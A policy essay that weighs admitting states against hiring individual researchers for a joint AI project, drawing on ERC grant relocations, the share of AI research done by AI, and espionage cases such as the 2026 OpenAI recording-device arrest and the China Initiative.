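A few years ago, British and Swiss scientists faced a similar choice about moving. The European Research Council (ERC) gives grants to individual scientists, worth up to €1.5 million over five years for those early in their careers. Times Higher Education's *More top-flight UK researchers join ERC's Brexit waiting room* explained that people of any nationality can apply, but they can use the money only in the EU or in a country associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Political disputes with Brussels kept Britain and Switzerland out of the programme from 2021. Scientists there who won grants in that year's round had to move to an eligible country or lose the money.

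Science|Business' *Winners of 27 European Research Council grants leave the UK and Switzerland* (2022) published the final tally:

| Where the winners worked | Winners | Moved and kept the grant | Stayed and lost the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 174 | 23 (13%) | 151 |
| Switzerland | 66 | 4 (6%) | 62 |

So 213 of the 240 stayed. The share who left Britain did not rise later, even as hopes of a quick settlement faded. By July 2023 the ERC had terminated 337 grants to British-based winners, and 41 winners, or 11% of the total, had left, according to Research Professional News' *European Research Council data reveal 337 terminated grants to UK winners*.

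Replacement money explains much of this. In November 2021 the British government guaranteed winners an equivalent grant if they stayed. The Swiss government matched the ERC's budget and duration, according to SERI, its research secretariat. Winners therefore chose between a European grant abroad and about the same sum at home. Moving gave them the ERC's prestige and a grant they could take to another university. Few would move a family and a laboratory for that, particularly with about two months to decide.

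Without the guarantee, more would surely have left. One winner, Dr Gammage, told Times Higher Education (*ERC grant winners quitting UK amid backstop uncertainty*) that other grants tied to Britain were the reason for staying, and that leaving would otherwise have been "100 per cent" certain. Others looked into splitting their time between a British university and one in the EU. European universities were also recruiting hard, and ten contacted one winner within a week.

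Some of those who left went home, or close to it. Giovanni Rosotti of the University of Leicester arranged a move to Milan. Rosotti told Research Professional News that keeping the Horizon Europe grant was a big part of the decision to "move back to Europe", though not the only reason (*Horizon Europe winners "disappointed" as time runs out*). An AI project might likewise have the most success with emigrants already thinking of returning.

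Switzerland used the period to recruit. SERI (2021) offered to fund scientists who had won a European grant elsewhere and then accepted a post at a Swiss institution. The national science foundation, SNSF, set up replacements for the missing grants and had approved 381 projects when it published its figures. More than three-quarters of the researchers already worked in Switzerland. The rest, up to about 95 people, came mainly from institutions in Germany, France, Britain, the United States and China. Only four winners from the 2021 round had left. Evidently, a rich country outside the European programme could still attract foreign scientists by funding them itself.

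The exclusion had a larger effect on younger scientists who had not yet committed themselves. British institutions hosted 70 winners of early-career grants in the 2022 round but only 32 in 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Number of UK-based ERC early-career grant winners halves*. The number of winners with British nationality stayed about the same, so much of the fall may have come from foreigners who no longer chose Britain as a base, although one year's results also depend on luck. Senior scientists hardly seem to have reacted. In the 2023 competition for established researchers, British institutions still won 42 of 255 grants, second only to Germany, according to Research Professional News' *UK winners of European Research Council grants must still move countries*.

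The ERC lost those 213 researchers because its own rules stopped it from paying people in London or Zurich. If it could have paid them there, it would have kept nearly all of them without British or Swiss membership. A joint AI project would avoid most of this loss if it ran offices in non-member states. If it employed people only inside its members' borders, it would lose all of these researchers, and each new member would then seem to bring many researchers whom the project had chosen to exclude.

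The figures are also discouraging for the bridge powers. If 11% of the 50 emigrants in the invented table above returned, the project would get five or six of them, far short of a majority. The true share could well be higher, because a biologist can do much the same experiment with British money as with European money, but no ordinary national grant pays for a frontier training run. A partnership with computers as good as those in California would offer something its members could not replace. Without such computers, researchers would have to give up better equipment to come home, which hardly any of the ERC winners had to do.

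### A worked example of the gain

The talent gained from admitting a state comes partly from people the project already employs and partly from new people. The following formula adds the two:

Gain = N × [a × c + (1 − a) × r]

- N is the number of the state's citizens who can do frontier work, leaving out emigrants who have become citizens of the host state.
- a is the share of them whom the project already employs.
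- c is the rise, because of membership, in the share of those employees who are allowed to do sensitive work.
- r is the rise, because of membership, in the share of all the others who contribute.

The table applies it to two imaginary states, and all the inputs are invented. One state is a close ally with good security agreements, and most of its researchers have not joined the project. The other has a large diaspora, and the project has already hired most of its best researchers.

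| | Close ally | State with a large diaspora |
|---|---|---|
| N | 200 | 400 |
| a | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| r | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Employees who gain access (N × a × c) | 40 | 64 |
| New contributors (N × (1 − a) × r) | 36 | 16 |
| **Total gain** | **76** | **80** |

The totals are almost equal, but access for people already on the payroll makes up about half of the ally's gain and four-fifths of the gain for the state with the large diaspora.

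The ranking could easily change, partly because an employee without access still does useful work. If giving an employee access adds only half as much to the project as a new person does, the ally's gain is worth 56 new people (20 + 36) and the other state's is worth 48 (32 + 16), so the smaller country ranks higher.

The host state may not need a treaty to get the access gain. It wrote the rules that keep these employees away from sensitive work, and it could change them, vet the employees itself or speed up their citizenship. If it did all that, membership would no longer change anyone's access, so c would be zero in both cases. The ally would then add 36 people, and the state with the large diaspora would add 16. The project could also reduce those numbers by opening better offices abroad. If half of the new contributors would have accepted a job in such an office, membership would add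 only 18 and 8 people.

The objection is mostly right, but the host state may have a good reason for some of its rules. It can't easily check an employee's past in another country, or punish someone who takes secrets home, unless that country helps. A promise of such help could justify giving employees access that would otherwise be unwise. But governments can exchange such promises in a security agreement, as India and the United States have done, without one joining the other's project. This part of the gain comes from membership only if the home state would refuse to cooperate on any other terms.

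The formula leaves out the effects that a state's membership can have on people of other nationalities. An American may become more willing to join, or the member's money may pay for computers that attract a Brazilian. Reserving posts for members' citizens would have the opposite effect, and could even make r negative if the quota kept out people whom the project would otherwise have hired.

### Research done by AI

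All of this assumes that a project will still need many more researchers when the new member's citizens arrive. AI does a growing share of the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work.

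Google DeepMind appears to depend more on people. In October, Google reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress. But DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

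The 26% and the 88% measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development the AI led, while Google counted changes to code in which a person had some part. If Claude planned and wrote a change and an engineer corrected one line, Anthropic could include that work in its 26%, and Google could include similar work in its 88%. Both figures are compatible with AI doing most of the typing while people still choose and correct much of the work.

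OpenAI's results show that AI's abilities are uneven. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and did well at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, and that OpenAI considered humans "still central" to AI development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) found early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research, based on Epoch AI's test.

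For now, this probably makes the best researchers more valuable and ordinary engineering labour less so. Someone who can choose a promising experiment can hand much of the coding to agents and test more ideas than before. A country that would mainly contribute thousands of competent programmers therefore has less to offer than it did in 2024. But each leading researcher also costs more to equip, and at $23,000 a day, 250 working days would cost $5.75 million. A project with a fixed amount of computing would have to take the computing for these agents from its training runs or from other people's agents.

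Access also becomes more important. When a government bars a foreign employee from the laboratory's best model, the employee now loses both the model they are trying to improve and their most capable assistant. An equally able American colleague could get far more done. In the worked example, this would make giving access to existing staff more valuable relative to adding new people without it.

The pace of change in AI research may be the biggest problem for a slow treaty. The AUKUS export exemption took effect almost three years after the partnership was announced. Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Even if that growth slowed sharply, AI might be leading most of the work before a new member's researchers had their passes. The host state could change its own visa and access rules much sooner.

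A project without the United States might need human researchers for longer, since its own AI would be weaker at first and it would have fewer chips to run automated researchers. It could rent American or Chinese models, but the owners or their governments could withdraw them. Abecassis and colleagues warn that if the leading systems match the best human experts at AI research, countries behind the frontier will probably fall further behind. A bridge-power project would therefore have to recruit its researchers and build its computers while human researchers could still make up for weaker AI.

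## Which route carries the greater risk of espionage?

Admitting a state generally carries a greater risk of espionage than hiring its researchers one by one. Any employee, foreign or American, might give the project's secrets to another country, and admitting a state doesn't remove that risk. It adds another, because the member's government will receive some secrets officially and may pass them on or fail to guard them. The main security advantage of membership is that a friendly government can help to check people, warn of threats and prosecute thieves.

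### How secrets leave

| How the secret leaves | Individual hiring | State membership |
|---|---|---|
| An employee chooses to spy | Possible with any employee | Also possible with staff whom members send |
| Someone pressures an employee through family or money | Easiest for a state that can reach the employee's relatives | A member can warn of a rival's methods, but could also apply pressure itself |
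| An employee quits and lawfully takes knowledge home | Common | Also common, but members can agree in advance on what returning staff may do |
| A government passes secrets on or fails to guard them | Does not arise, because no foreign government receives any | Possible with every member |

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as an engineer at Google, is the clearest example in AI of an employee who chose to spy. He copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Google had hired Ding directly, but a joint project can also admit spies. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos as part of the British team.

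An employee who never meant to spy can be pressured into it. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and American senators cite it as a security risk, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). In practice, where an employee's family lives may matter more than the law. A police visit to an engineer's parents in Shanghai puts just as much pressure on an engineer who has become an American citizen. Debt can make anyone vulnerable, including people with no foreign connections.

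A researcher who quits can't lawfully take files, but can take everything they have learned about which methods work. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Taking this knowledge to a new employer is not espionage, and counterintelligence officers can do little about it. A treaty could at least limit what member states' citizens may work on when they go home, though the Quebec Agreement placed no such limit on the British scientists at Los Alamos.

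Governments can lose secrets without meaning to. In 2016 hackers broke into a defence contractor in Australia, one of the United States' closest allies, and took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it about the F-35 fighter. The firm had about 50 employees and still used default passwords. The data was unclassified, but American arms export rules covered it.

The risk of theft depends heavily on how many places hold a secret. Suppose that each of nine founding members has a 5% chance per year of losing whatever it holds (the figure is invented). If all nine hold a complete copy of the model's weights, the chance that at least one of them loses it in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. If each instead holds one of nine encrypted parts, and the weights are useless without all nine, a thief would have to steal from every member.

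Forethought's plan would divide the model's weights into nine parts if this proves feasible. But a data centre needs all the weights to run the model, so the project's data centres abroad would presumably have to use complete copies.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. The company fired him the same day.

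The complaint alleges that Alfozan installed the device on about 28 September (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). He had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, but cameras showed him near it on several dates. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) reports a further allegation that he spent over a month planning the act with ChatGPT and an internal AI tool.

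Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The prosecutors' wider suspicions concern Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a memo in which they said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative there. When this person wrote in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, he replied "100", apparently in agreement. He also told this person that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, and he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia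 for 12 October. But Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes the prosecutors as saying that he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers said that the allegations were out of character and that the flight was prepaid. Prosecutors also alleged that a Saudi military officer rebooked a flight out of the country for Alfozan's wife after the arrest. The defence answered that the officer was her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

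Judge Alex Tse at first kept the former OpenAI engineer in jail as a flight risk. Tse was troubled that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay the engineer's entire bail, whatever the amount. But on 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quoted the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that the engineer would pay half the bond and three friends would guarantee the rest.

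The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was over. Constantin reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) that the trial will begin on 20 January 2027.

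The government has made a fairly specific allegation about who planted the device but has very little public evidence about who was meant to receive the recordings, so it is too early to count the case as an example of state espionage.

### Would a nationality rule have kept him out?

According to Forlini, Alfozan came to the United States in 2011 to study at MIT and has been a permanent resident since 2020. He was therefore not a foreign person under the export rules, and an order like the one against Anthropic in June would not have affected his access.

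If OpenAI had been doing classified work, the suspect in the eavesdropping case would normally have been excluded, because clearances normally require American citizenship. But one of his lawyers told the court that he was only weeks from becoming a citizen, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026). Once he was a citizen, he could have applied for a full clearance, although investigators would have looked at his foreign contacts.

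OpenAI had already barred him from the conference room, so a rule limiting what foreigners may see would have added little there. Only a rule keeping him out of the building would have made much difference. A review of his outside contacts would have been more useful than a check of his immigration status. In 2025 he became a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, and prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with the royal. Many innocent engineers get job offers from their home countries, but a reviewer could at least have asked about the partnership and the contact.

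### Chinese nationals at American national laboratories

The strongest demands for exclusion concern China and extend well beyond AI companies. The US Energy Department oversees 17 national laboratories, whose research ranges from nuclear weapons to clean energy. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, the department is also building an AI and supercomputing platform for science.

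On 13 January 2026 Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary to protect this programme by banning Chinese nationals from the laboratories. The ban would cover "any national laboratory site, information, or technology" (Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the senators wrote in their letter that 3,200 Chinese nationals were approved for access in fiscal year 2024. That count left out permanent residents, so the senators thought there were probably hundreds or even thousands more.

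The Washington Times (2026) set out their reasons. Checking so many people can overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff, and the checks can't identify who has links to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The Chinese government can also compel scientists who have no apparent link to it to hand over what they have learned. This last point is the strongest, because a background check covers only what someone has already done, not how they would respond to a later threat. But the letter's prediction that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP" is hard to believe of most of 3,200 people.

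Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote again in June, citing over 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. That figure does not show an increase, since one person can make several visits. Their bill, the GATE Act, would restrict access for citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Lee's office complained in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) that Democrats were blocking it in committee. A House version followed in August, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). A similar law covering AI companies would not have applied to Alfozan, because Saudi Arabia is not on the list.

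Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department under-secretary, recommended a ban that the department could waive for individuals, the South China Morning Post reported. This would be less wasteful than a complete ban, as long as officials granted waivers before researchers gave up waiting.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, applied similar reasoning to a government-backed AI project. It described insiders as one of such a project's main weaknesses, especially staff with ties to China, whom Beijing could pressure. The report relied heavily on interviews with unnamed people in laboratories and government. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check how often the incidents they describe happen.

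The difficulty is that such reasoning would exclude many researchers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) pointed out that so many top AI researchers come from China that the government might be unable to finish vetting a large share of those a secret project wanted. Excluding all of them would mean losing much of the talent that American universities and companies have spent decades recruiting.

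### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to find and prosecute people who stole technology for China. Prosecutors also charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms, which is a different offence from spying.

Several of these cases collapsed. Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in 2021. An FBI agent admitted in court to using false information about him, and the judge acquitted Hu after the jury failed to reach a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and naturalised American. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas.

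MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the initiative's cases in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the more than 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of them. The conviction rate makes the programme look worse than it was, because some defendants were hackers in China whom American courts were unlikely to try. Still, only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. The department ended the programme in February 2022. It said it had found no racial bias in its decisions but conceded that the programme had created a damaging perception of bias.

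The campaign also had successes. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to get jet-engine secrets from an engineer of Chinese origin at GE Aviation. The engineer cooperated with the FBI, which lured Xu to Belgium. The Belgians arrested and extradited him, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years. The FBI would have found it much harder to catch Xu if GE had refused to employ engineers with ties to China, or if this one had been too frightened of the FBI to help.

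Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Scientists who felt unsafe may have been more likely to respond, and thinking about leaving doesn't mean someone will leave. But Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions reported in 2024 that departures of Chinese-born scientists had increased by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China.

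These figures are compatible with the finding that 87 of 100 Chinese-trained AI researchers were still at American institutions in 2025, because a 75% increase in a small annual departure rate still leaves most people where they were. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, since Chinese universities were offering better pay and the pandemic had separated families. But each departure the programme caused gave China a trained scientist without any spying. A security measure that drives out a hundred innocent researchers to stop one thief could easily help China more than the thief would.

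### What convictions show about nationality

Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute identified 1,485 people who spied or committed related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were foreign-born, 39% were native-born, and the birthplace of the rest was unknown. Immigrants were about six times as likely as native-born Americans to appear on the list.

Immigration therefore seems to increase the risk, but an all-American project would still not be safe. The figures are a poor guide to AI laboratories, because the government was the victim in over four-fifths of the cases, and the total includes illegal exports of weapons and equipment but leaves out spies who were never caught. The figures also sort people by birthplace, which groups naturalised citizens with foreigners, so the 60% is not the share who were foreign citizens.

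The legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015. He inferred ethnicity from names, so his study doesn't show what share of defendants were citizens either. About 22% of defendants with Asian names were never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. If prosecutors bring weaker cases against Asian defendants, arrest counts will exaggerate the share of spying done by Asian people. Conviction counts are better, but they still depend on whom the FBI chose to investigate.

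### What laboratories do, and what a home state could add

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and others have argued for fixing basic security first. Good access controls work against spies of every nationality, including native-born Americans. The project also loses no talent by using them, unless they make working there unbearable.

AI Frontiers describes some possible safeguards. The National Security Agency began to require two people to approve high-risk tasks, and to watch its staff for unusual behaviour, after Edward Snowden, an American contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013. A report by RAND, an American research institute, proposes five levels of security for AI models, and the highest is meant to stop the world's best spy agencies. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full model's weights.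 The harshest restrictions would therefore affect only small groups.

That would suit the graded vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose. But guarding the weights would not protect the methods for training a model, which can be as valuable as the weights and which hundreds of researchers may need to know. The recorder at OpenAI could have picked up strategy and research results without its owner ever accessing a model.

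AI laboratories have been improving their defences against espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

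In *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, Casiano (2026) reported complaints from advocacy groups that a lack of federal oversight leaves AI companies' secrets vulnerable. OpenAI's own staff found the recorder within about two days, in what Forlini describes as a routine sweep. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't know what such sweeps miss.

A home state could help most with facts that a laboratory can't check. Anthropic has said that people using false identities apply for its jobs. The British or Indian government could quickly confirm whether a passport and a degree are real, which a former CIA officer in San Francisco would struggle to do lawfully.

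The home state's vetting is much less useful when that state may be the one spying. If Saudi Arabia had belonged to a joint project and vouched for an engineer in Alfozan's position, its assurance would have done nothing to allay the suspicion that prosecutors raised. The host state should therefore check everybody itself, which the Americans failed to do with Fuchs, and treat the home state's file as extra evidence.

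Membership could also make it harder for spies to escape punishment. When Judge Tse first refused bail, he said the case would be over if Alfozan left the country. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia or China. A project could require its members to hand over anyone accused of stealing its secrets or, if their law forbids extradition, to prosecute the accused at home. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids extraditing German citizens in most cases.

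Britain and India already have extradition treaties with the United States, so admitting them to the project would add little. A promise from China to extradite suspects would add far more, if the project could rely on China to hand over its own spies.
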